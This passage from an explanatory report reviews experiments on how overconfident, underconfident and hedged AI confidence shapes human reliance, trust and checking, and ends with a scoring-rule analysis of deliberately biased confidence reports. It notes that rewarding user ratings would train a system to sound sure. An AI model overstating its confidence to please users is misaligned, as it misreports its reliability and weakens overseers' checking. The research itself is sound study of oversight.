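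The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so the under-reliance rates imply that the average participant switched to a correct AI answer on 3.5 photos with the underconfident AI, 5.7 with the calibrated one and 5.6 with the overconfident one. The net gains were only 2.0, 3.6 and 2.2 photos, so participants must also have given up right answers on about 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5 photos. Compared with calibrated confidence, underconfidence led to about two fewer corrections and about half a mistake fewer per participant. Overconfidence barely changed the number of corrections but added 1.4 mistakes. The total damage was about the same, since the 0.7-point difference between the two miscalibrated groups is less than half its standard error.

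Most participants thought the AI's confidence was about right even when it was too low or too high, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups. Unlike the clerk, who sees the right answer when she opens a scan, these participants never learned the right answers, so underconfidence was as hard for them to notice as overconfidence.

### Telling people that the confidence is off

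Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people, this time telling them before the practice photos whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned whether each practice answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. This information raised the share who recognised the miscalibration to 73.8% with the overconfident AI and 76.2% with the underconfident one.

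Their final answers hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the underconfident AI, people still rejected many correct answers even though they knew it understated its confidence. Under-reliance was 80.3% and accuracy rose by 7.0 points, neither significantly different from before.

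The message gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its examples used a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% that people managed alone, and so would have reason to reject the advice. This may explain part of the extra under-reliance with the overconfident AI, but not the result with the underconfident AI, where adding 20 points should have made participants accept more advice.

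A loss of trust fits both results better. People who knew the AI was overconfident rated their trust in the accuracy of its answers at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. For the underconfident AI, the ratings were 4.4 and 5.0. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout. Participants with the calibrated AI received the same feedback on its mistakes, and their trust did not fall significantly, so seeing the mistakes was probably not the cause. People seem to have taken poor calibration as a sign of poor ability.

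### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer and low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the labels were reversed, and on five the label was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

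The researchers call the fitting labels calibrated and the backwards ones miscalibrated. But the labels differ more in discrimination than in calibration, because the fitting labels give high confidence to all the right advice and low confidence to all the wrong advice, and the backwards labels do the reverse. Few real systems are so good or so bad. The two sets also used different puzzles, and everyone saw the sets in the same order, so differences in difficulty or practice may explain some of the 18-point gap.

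The study uses two bias ratios to explain the loss of accuracy. The automation bias ratio covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the conservatism bias ratio covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Each ratio divides the number of wrong final answers by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 1 means that half the final answers were wrong.

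| | Fitting labels | Backwards labels |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 (12% ended wrong) | 0.46 (32% ended wrong) |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 (35% ended wrong) | 6.29 (86% ended wrong) |

When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer nearly always stayed wrong. This caused most of the lost accuracy because the AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot test got only about 26% right. If their mistakes are independent, the person is wrong and the AI right on 37% of puzzles, and the person is right and the AI wrong on only 13%. The advice could therefore correct people nearly three times as often as it could mislead them. When the rates in the table are weighted by these percentages, missed corrections lowered accuracy by about 19 points and abandoned right answers lowered it by less than 3.

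The balance would be different for people who were better at the puzzles. If they could solve 74% of them alone and responded to the labels in the same way, each kind of mistake would lower their score by about 7 points.

Participants valued high confidence more than accurate confidence. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Advice scored 2.21 when its confidence labels matched its accuracy and 2.09 when the labels were reversed. Training a system on such ratings would reward it for sounding sure. Fregosi and colleagues also caution that high-stakes work should not rely on an earlier finding by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that exaggerated confidence can improve people's decisions.

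### Whether the person or the AI is better at the task

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) varied the AI's skill. In the experiment, 135 people identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three image classifiers, which were worse than, about as good as, or better than the average person. About half the participants saw the classifier's confidence in each possible answer, shown as shades of green, and the rest saw only its top choice.

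Displaying the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no clear difference with the middle one. People with the best classifier switched answers less often when they could see its confidence, while those with the worst switched more often. The worst classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, so the harm could have come from its low accuracy or from its misleading confidence. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these two explanations.

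People can also fail to benefit from an AI that is much more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, they got only 49.8% of the questions right. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done far better by copying every answer. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help; accuracy with them was 48.8%.

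Experienced people who had a reason to win came much closer to using AI well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right on 42.8% of these questions, and their final answers were right on 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent was right on 59.4%.

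Teams missed correct AI help more often than wrong AI answers misled them. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. In every 1,000 questions, teams started out right on 428 and lost about seven of those right answers. They started out wrong on roughly 384 where at least one agent was right, and missed at least 15 right answers.

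The tournament did not vary the displayed confidence, so it can't show that underconfidence caused teams to miss help. When a team and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' confidence did little better than chance. Agreement between answers influenced teams far more than confidence did. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team missed the available help 64.5% of the time. Teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong one.

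When teams saw an agent's answer before using it, they mostly erred by missing out on its help. But on other questions, an agent could answer for the team at any moment unless the team had muted it. In hindsight, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late and 18% too early, though the early ones were further from the best moment.

### How sure people are of themselves

If people accept advice only when the AI seems more likely to be right than they are, misjudging their own ability can do the same harm as a mistake in the AI's confidence. Such a person who is 60% likely to be right but feels 90% sure will reject good advice from an AI that correctly reports 80%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of confidence in one's first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

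In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, averaging 60% on ten profiles, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right. People who saw these scores relied less on the AI than people who saw only its answers, so they over-relied less but under-relied more. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

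People whose confidence in themselves was poorly calibrated had higher rates of both under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). These correlations may come partly from how Ma and colleagues defined the two rates, which count every wrong final answer, including those a person would have given without the AI. A participant who is bad at the task will tend to score worse on both rates and on calibration.

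Later experiments by Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that self-confidence matters, because they changed how confident people were. Asking people to think of reasons why their first answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, and so did telling them after each answer whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure. When people worked with an AI, calibrating their self-confidence reduced under-reliance and improved performance but did not reduce over-reliance.

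*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's stated confidence. This helps an overconfident person if she is surer than the AI, because her confidence falls, but harms her if she is less sure than the AI, because her confidence rises further above her accuracy. An overconfident AI may therefore make some overseers surer not only of the AI's wrong answers but also of their own.

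### Hedging in words

Language models usually express doubt in words instead of numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to such wording. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

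| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI never hedged | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half of answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half of answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | (58.4% gave the same answer) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nearly nine points. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests they did so by making people less likely to accept wrong answers. The smaller changes with impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

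Participants could search the web, which makes this experiment closer to real oversight than the photo and puzzle tasks. Without the AI, people reported basing their answer on their own search for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% with an AI that never hedged. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people did so for 34.1% of questions when the AI hedged and 23.0% when it didn't. This group was also about as accurate when the AI didn't hedge (73.6%) as when it did (75.7%). The hedges may therefore have made people more careful with all of the AI's answers, including the unhedged ones.

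Doubting the AI did little harm here because the AI was of little use. Always agreeing with it would have been right only half the time, and people who never saw it did slightly better than those who saw it hedge. The AI in the logic-puzzle experiment was also right half the time, but the people it advised were right only about a quarter of the time, so doubting its correct answers hurt them a lot. Kim and colleagues' result supports hedging by an AI that is less accurate than its user would be after a search, but it does not show that random doubt would help with a more accurate AI.

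Which answers are hedged matters more when the AI's answers are useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed by the experimenters with hedges placed by the system. When the experimenters hedged all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers instead of 59%. Acceptance of right answers fell only from 79% to 74%. When the system chose what to hedge based on its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant, while acceptance of the hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%.

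More than two-thirds of the system's hedges were on wrong answers, but by these figures the hedges did about as much harm as good. Hedging reduced acceptance of the 29 wrong answers by 16 points, which prevents about five errors, and reduced acceptance of the 13 right answers by 37 points, which loses about five correct answers. Acceptance of right answers had further to fall because it was higher to begin with. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that the system failed to hedge, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance, though the numbers are small.

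With current methods, it is hard to get language models to hedge in the right places. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models hedged little and used hedging words inconsistently.

People's responses also depend on the level of detail at which uncertainty is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared marking uncertainty on small pieces of text, on the relations an answer asserted and on the whole answer. Marks on small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they got better at finding errors. Marks on relations did not make people agree more, but did make them search the web and open links less often. They reported relying on the AI's uncertainty information, which suggests that they used it in place of their own checks. A display meant to direct an overseer's checking can therefore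 reduce it.

### Stakes, checks and error rates outside the laboratory

In these experiments, every wrong final answer counts the same, whatever caused it. An overseer may lose far more by accepting a wrong output than by failing to use a right one, and this would change the ranking of overconfidence and underconfidence. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, people using the overconfident AI gave up a right answer for a wrong one about 1.4 more times each than people using the calibrated AI. People using the underconfident AI missed 2.2 more corrections each, but gave up about 0.5 fewer right answers. If giving up a right answer for a wrong one did ten times as much harm as missing a correction, overconfidence would be much worse. Above a ratio of about four, the underconfident AI would do better than the calibrated one. This assumes that people would behave the same way with more at stake,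 though Li and colleagues expect that they might be more cautious.

Most of the tasks also give participants no way to check the AI's answer. A participant who doubts the AI's answer about a photo can only use her own guess, which is often wrong, so underconfidence shows up as under-reliance. The clerk can open the scan when she doubts the AI, so she mainly loses time. The photo and puzzle experiments may therefore overstate how many errors underconfidence causes where good checks are available. They also don't measure the time such checks take.

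The AIs in the photo, puzzle and medical experiments were wrong on 30% to 50% of questions, which gave people many chances to be misled. With Li and colleagues' photos, if people and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is right and the person wrong on about 24% of photos, while the person is right and the AI wrong on about 20%. If the AI's accuracy were 98%, these figures would be 34% and 1.3%. Rejecting good advice would then cause far more errors than accepting bad advice, and so do more harm, unless people could check the AI's answers or its rare mistakes were very harmful.

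Scripted confidence is also simpler than a real model's. Li and colleagues shifted average confidence by ten points for the whole task, whereas language models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, which the overseer may also struggle with. The sessions were short, too. Kim and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes, and even *Learning to Trust* (2026), which tests whether people learn from experience to correct a misleading score, had a median session length of about nine minutes. Sessions this short can't show whether someone still opens the scans, or reads them properly, after months of needless warnings.

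## Experiments on how advisers lose and regain trust

Most people who judged photos or puzzles with an AI's help never learned which of its answers were right, so they had little chance to correct for its overconfidence or underconfidence. An overseer who works with one system for months finds out whether at least some of its answers were right. Research on human advisers shows how this feedback changes trust, and newer experiments test its effect on trust in AI.

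### How people weigh advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. Researchers measure the adviser's influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

On average, people move about two-fifths of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. For example, someone who guesses that two cities are 100 miles apart and hears 200 would settle on 140, giving the advice a weight of 0.4. If the adviser is as accurate as they are and makes independent mistakes, they would do better to move halfway, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this underuse of advice egocentric discounting. They also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good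 reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

People therefore lean towards under-reliance even before an adviser expresses any doubt. This caution may be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but that trusting too readily outside the laboratory can have very bad consequences.

### Confidence before and after errors come to light

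In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other made the same predictions with about 15 points more confidence, for example 80% instead of 65%. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought an adviser had made, although both had made the same number. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

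The students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how each stock performed. Both advisers were right on 18 of 24 stocks. When a stock rises as predicted, a forecast of 80% looks better than one of 65%, so a student who compared the advisers one stock at a time would have found the overconfident one closer to the outcome on those 18 stocks.

Trusting confidence often works with people. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Those who were confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right, and a second study with 498 people found the same. People who were confident in their abilities in general were no better at the task and may have been worse. An overseer who trusts an AI's confidence in the same way will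 be misled if that confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, as with the Apple model.

Confidence can make an adviser less credible once the adviser's errors become visible. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), college students judged the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's description of the study, students at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unconfident witness after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In *The benefits of knowing what you know* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008), participants chose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. They assumed that a confident witness was likely to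 be right until they had evidence of the witness's calibration, and then relied on that evidence instead.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with money at stake. In their first study, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture and who gave a ten-pound range. Some advisers averaged 95% confidence and others 30%. On the first five photos, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. The second study, with 377 people and only five photos, included a group that received the same kind of free feedback.

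| Adviser | Credibility rating, first study | Credibility rating, second study (free feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right but hesitant | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong but confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Among advisers who were always wrong, confident ones scored about 0.6 points lower than hesitant ones. Among those who were always right, hesitant ones scored 0.33 points lower than confident ones in the first study and 0.14 points lower in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants therefore punished overconfidence roughly two to four times as heavily as underconfidence.

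Confidence had much less effect on what participants did. In the last five photos of the first study, every adviser gave correct advice without stating confidence, and participants got no feedback. Those whose adviser had been right earlier gave the advice a weight of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for those whose adviser had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no clear difference. Participants who had learned to distrust their adviser thus ignored much good advice, and without feedback they couldn't discover that the advice had improved.

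### People check confident advisers less

The other two groups in the second study had a harder time finding out how good their adviser was. One group got no feedback, and its members gave confident advisers a weight of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60. They followed advisers who were always wrong about as closely as those who were always right (0.79 and 0.77).

The last group could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy for one lottery ticket per photo, half the most a participant could earn on that photo. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants with a hesitant adviser bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photos, compared with 0.63 for those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often participants bought feedback.

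Overconfidence therefore reduced the checking that could have exposed it. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42. Those who did buy it gave them almost equal weights, 0.67 and 0.68. The feedback may not explain this difference, because people chose whether to buy it and the buyers may have been more careful from the start. The feedback also arrived only after the final guess, so it could improve later decisions but not the current one. By contrast, the clerk who opens a scan corrects that invoice and also learns something about the system.

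### Betting on an AI's answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how trust in an AI changes after it makes mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, then learned whether they had won or lost. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

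The control group of 39 people saw ordinary answers throughout. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five misleading ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. In one group, of 30 people, the misleading answers were wrong but shown with 70% to 100% confidence. In the other, of 40 people, they were correct but shown with 10% to 40% confidence.

The confidence attached to the ordinary answers was too low, although the researchers call these answers calibrated. It averaged about 57%, while 70% of the answers were right. It still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, since every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. A participant who accepted only answers with confidence of 45% or more would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% for the control group.

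| | Control | Confident errors | Hesitant correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bet | 7 cents | 5 cents | Lower than control, but much less affected than after confident errors |
| Judgments that were correct | 89% | 78% | |
| Earnings per question after the misleading answers | 5.2 cents | 4.0 cents | 4.2 cents |

Confident errors clearly damaged trust more, as measured by the bets. In a separate analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents. But earnings fell almost equally in the two groups.

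The payoffs partly explain this. Participants lost their bet whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the two kinds of miscalibration therefore had the same effect on payoff, even though people forgave one more readily than the other. In real oversight the two errors are seldom equally harmful. The researchers give the example of cancer screening, where a doctor's manual check does less harm than a misdiagnosis.

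Earnings depended on the size of the bets and how often participants judged correctly. If bet size is unrelated to being right, average earnings equal the average bet times the share of correct judgments minus the share of wrong ones. For the control group, this gives 7 × (0.89 − 0.11) = 5.5 cents, close to the actual 5.2. A group can therefore make up for worse judgments with larger bets. With an average bet of 6.5 cents, for example, a group would earn 4.2 cents if it judged about 82% of answers correctly. The people who saw hesitant correct answers probably lost more through wrong judgments than through small bets. They may have learned that an answer with low confidence could well be right, although every later answer with confidence below 45% was wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation.

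The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgment, so someone who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet shows that a participant was unsure how to interpret the AI's answer, which is not quite the same as thinking the AI unreliable. Small bets also reflect caution, because anyone who expects to be right more than half the time maximises her average winnings by betting the maximum. A participant who followed the 45% rule and always bet the full 10 cents would have earned about 8.3 cents per question, well above what the control group earned.

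### How many errors it takes

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors from one to nine, with 27 to 39 people in each group.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
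| 1 | 6.2 cents | 87% | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 84% | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 80% | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 72% | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

The drop in bets after a single error could have been due to chance. Bets fell further with three and five errors, then levelled off, while earnings kept falling. The groups that saw five or more errors got better at reading the AI's confidence towards the end, but their bets hardly rose. Part of the recovery in reading its confidence may be an artefact, because the figures up to question 40 may include the errors themselves.

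Distrust also spread to work on which the AI had made no confident errors. In another version, the questions mixed trivia and mathematics, and the AI made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Similarly, a clerk who catches the invoice reader confidently misreading a smudged scan may start to check clean prints too. A general-purpose AI is more exposed to this effect than a specialised one because overseers use it for many kinds of work.

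A person's history predicted their bets much better than the confidence on the screen did. The researchers' predictions from the AI's current confidence alone were off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2 cents they got by predicting the same bet every time. Adding the person's earlier bets and results reduced the error to 2.0 cents. Some of this improvement must come from stable differences between people, since a cautious person bets little from the start. Even so, two overseers who see the same confidence score may act on it quite differently.

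### Learning to correct a constant bias

People have a better chance of adapting to an AI whose confidence is always too high or always too low. Li and Steyvers, in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence. Participants judged whether it was right, learned the answer at once and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

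The AI was right half the time in all four versions, which differed only in the confidence it displayed.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

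Overconfidence did more damage at first. In the first ten rounds, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% of the standard AI's. By the last ten rounds, they accepted only 19% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and had learned to interpret it as well as they did the other AIs.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which each person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into a belief about its chance of being right, v:

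log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms turn probabilities into log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero and probabilities near 0% or 100% are far from zero. The person's baseline trust, b, raises or lowers her belief regardless of the AI's confidence, and w is her sensitivity to differences in that confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, her belief equals the AI's confidence.

At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people believed that an answer given at 50% confidence had a 65% chance of being right. These values imply that they would accept any answer given at more than about 30% confidence. That is close to 25%, the best cut-off for the underconfident AI, but far from 75%, the best cut-off for the overconfident AI, which fits the poor early results with overconfidence. It also means that people began by trusting the AI too much. People who hear another person's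 advice after making their own estimate do not start this way, but people in the dot task had no estimate of their own to defend.

After each round, the person compares what happened with what she expected, and a larger surprise changes her baseline trust more. If she believed an answer had a 90% chance of being right, her trust falls a lot when it is wrong and barely rises when it is right. The model multiplies the surprise by a learning rate, which can differ between right and wrong answers. Sensitivity changes in the same way, except that answers with very high or very low confidence change it more.

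After 50 rounds, b had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. People now believed that an answer given at 50% confidence had about a 13% chance of being right if it came from the overconfident AI and about a 92% chance if it came from the underconfident one. At that confidence, the overconfident AI was in fact almost always wrong and the underconfident AI almost always right.

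People learned most from different outcomes depending on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones, so confident mistakes did most to lower trust. With the underconfident AI, the rate was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones, so people learned mainly from hesitant answers that turned out to be correct.

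People struggled with the reversed AI, whose high confidence meant that an answer was probably wrong. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in this group still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn ended up ignoring the AI's confidence. People can therefore correct for a general bias much more easily than for reversed confidence.

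The experiment made learning about as easy as possible. An ideal participant could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the AI's AUROC would be above 0.99. No amount of practice would help an overseer use confidence scores like the Apple model's. People also adapted much better than the photo-experiment participants whom Li and colleagues had warned about miscalibration. Those participants got feedback on only ten practice answers, and their AI's mistakes were harder to spot.

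### A constant bias and a sudden failure

People overcame constant overconfidence within 50 rounds, but five confident errors lowered their bets for the following 45 questions. One reason is that people could lower the overconfident AI's stated confidence by a similar amount each time, and this correction stayed useful. A correction based on the five errors stopped being useful once the errors ended. Ignoring them would have been best, but participants couldn't know that the AI would make no more. Smaller bets were reasonable after 15 questions, when a third of the AI's answers had been misleading, but bets were still low after 60 questions, when the share had fallen to 8%.

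The two experiments also measured different things. Li and Steyvers counted correct judgments, and by that measure people in the betting game recovered too. After question 40, those who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group. Their bets did not recover. The dot experiment had no comparable measure, because every judgment was worth one cent. An overseer may learn to tell an AI's good outputs from its bad ones and still check more of them than necessary.

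When people have learned to correct for an AI's bias, that correction can cause errors if the AI changes. Suppose a developer replaces the overconfident AI in the dot experiment with the standard one and tells nobody. The model's average values imply that people would still accept only answers above about 66% confidence, and would at first reject roughly a quarter of the right ones. Confidence scores can also shift when the AI model stays the same. Yorke found that small differences in set-up can change them enough to send far more outputs for review. A stable bias may therefore do less harm than confidence that is better calibrated on average but shifts with every update.

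### When feedback is late or missing

In both AI experiments, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, including the ones they accepted. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces people's overconfidence in their own judgment, but that feedback in ordinary life is more often "spotty, delayed, and biased". Police officers, for example, become more confident that they can detect lies as they gain experience.

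The AI's confidence also affects the feedback an overseer gets, because it influences which answers she checks. When the system is underconfident, the clerk needlessly checks hesitant answers that turn out to be correct. In the dot experiment, such cases taught people the most about the underconfident AI. As she learns, she can lower the confidence level below which she checks an answer, provided that she keeps reading the scans carefully. Confident mistakes taught people the most about an overconfident AI, but the clerk rarely sees one because she pays those invoices without opening them.

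Some of the wrong payments will come to light later, but they won't be a representative sample, because suppliers will probably complain about underpayments and may keep quiet about overpayments. By the time a complaint arrives, the clerk may not remember whether the system had expressed confidence in the payment or doubt about it.

Late discovery of errors can also turn over-reliance into under-reliance. An overconfident system looks sound while its errors stay hidden, so the clerk may check too little for months. When several confident errors surface together, she is in much the same position as the people in the betting game, whose trust fell sharply and also fell on unrelated questions. She may then check far too much. Nobody has yet tested this sequence over weeks of real work. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

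The clerk could get the missing evidence by spot-checking invoices she would otherwise pay without looking, but the rarer the errors are, the more checks she needs. So the more accurate a system becomes, the longer its remaining overconfidence can go unnoticed.

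## Reporting confidence with a deliberate bias

Spot checks take time, and an overseer who skips them may never learn that her AI is overconfident. The developer could try to protect her by making the AI report less confidence than its accuracy warrants. A missed error is usually worse than a needless check, so an AI that errs on the low side should do less harm than one that errs equally in both directions. Lijo advises reviewers to err in the paranoid direction for the same reason.

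The opposite proposal is to overstate confidence, because people often give advice too little weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a person who follows an AI only if its confidence exceeds her own by ten percentage points. If she is 70% sure and the AI reports 75%, she keeps her answer. If the AI reports 81% instead, she switches, and her chance of being right rises from 70% to 75%.

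Both proposals assume that the overseer is making a mistake. Understatement helps someone who accepts outputs too readily given the harm an error would do, and overstatement helps someone who trusts the AI less than its accuracy warrants. The clerk with the invoices makes neither mistake. She pays at 90% or above because a wrong payment costs her ten times as much as checking an invoice, so her threshold already allows for the cost of errors. If the AI also lowers its confidence to allow for that cost, the cost is counted twice.

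### How training can produce a bias

Developers can train a model to state its confidence by scoring the stated confidence against whether the answer was right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls a scoring rule proper if a model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right. Under squared error, which is a proper rule, a model that states confidence r loses (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong. If the true chance is p, the average loss is lowest at r = p.

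Now suppose the developer multiplies the loss on wrong answers by w. The average loss becomes

p(1 − r)² + w(1 − p)r²

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best report:

r = p / (p + w(1 − p))

With w = 3, a model that is 90% likely to be right reports 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. A weight below 1 produces overconfidence.

| True chance of being right | Best report, w = 1/3 | Best report, w = 1 | Best report, w = 3 | Best report, w = 9 |
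|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 98% | 99.3% | 98% | 94% | 84% |

The weight divides the odds of being right by w. If w is 3, a 90% chance, or odds of nine to one, becomes odds of three to one, or 75%. Because every answer's odds are divided by the same number, the answers stay in the same order, and the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

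An overseer who knows w can recover the true chance:

p = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

She converts 75% back to 90%, or lowers her checking threshold from 90% to 75%. Either way, she makes the same decisions she would have made with a calibrated AI.

An overseer who doesn't know about the weight keeps her threshold at 90%. With w = 3, she now accepts only outputs whose true chance of being right is above 96.4%, as if an error cost 28 times as much as a check instead of ten times. If ten times was correct, she wastes effort checking every output between 90% and 96.4%. But if an error costs her firm 100 times as much as a check, the right threshold is 99%, and the bias moves her closer to it. A weight of 11 would bring her to 99%. This is the best case for understatement, but to choose that weight the developer must know both her threshold and the firm's costs.

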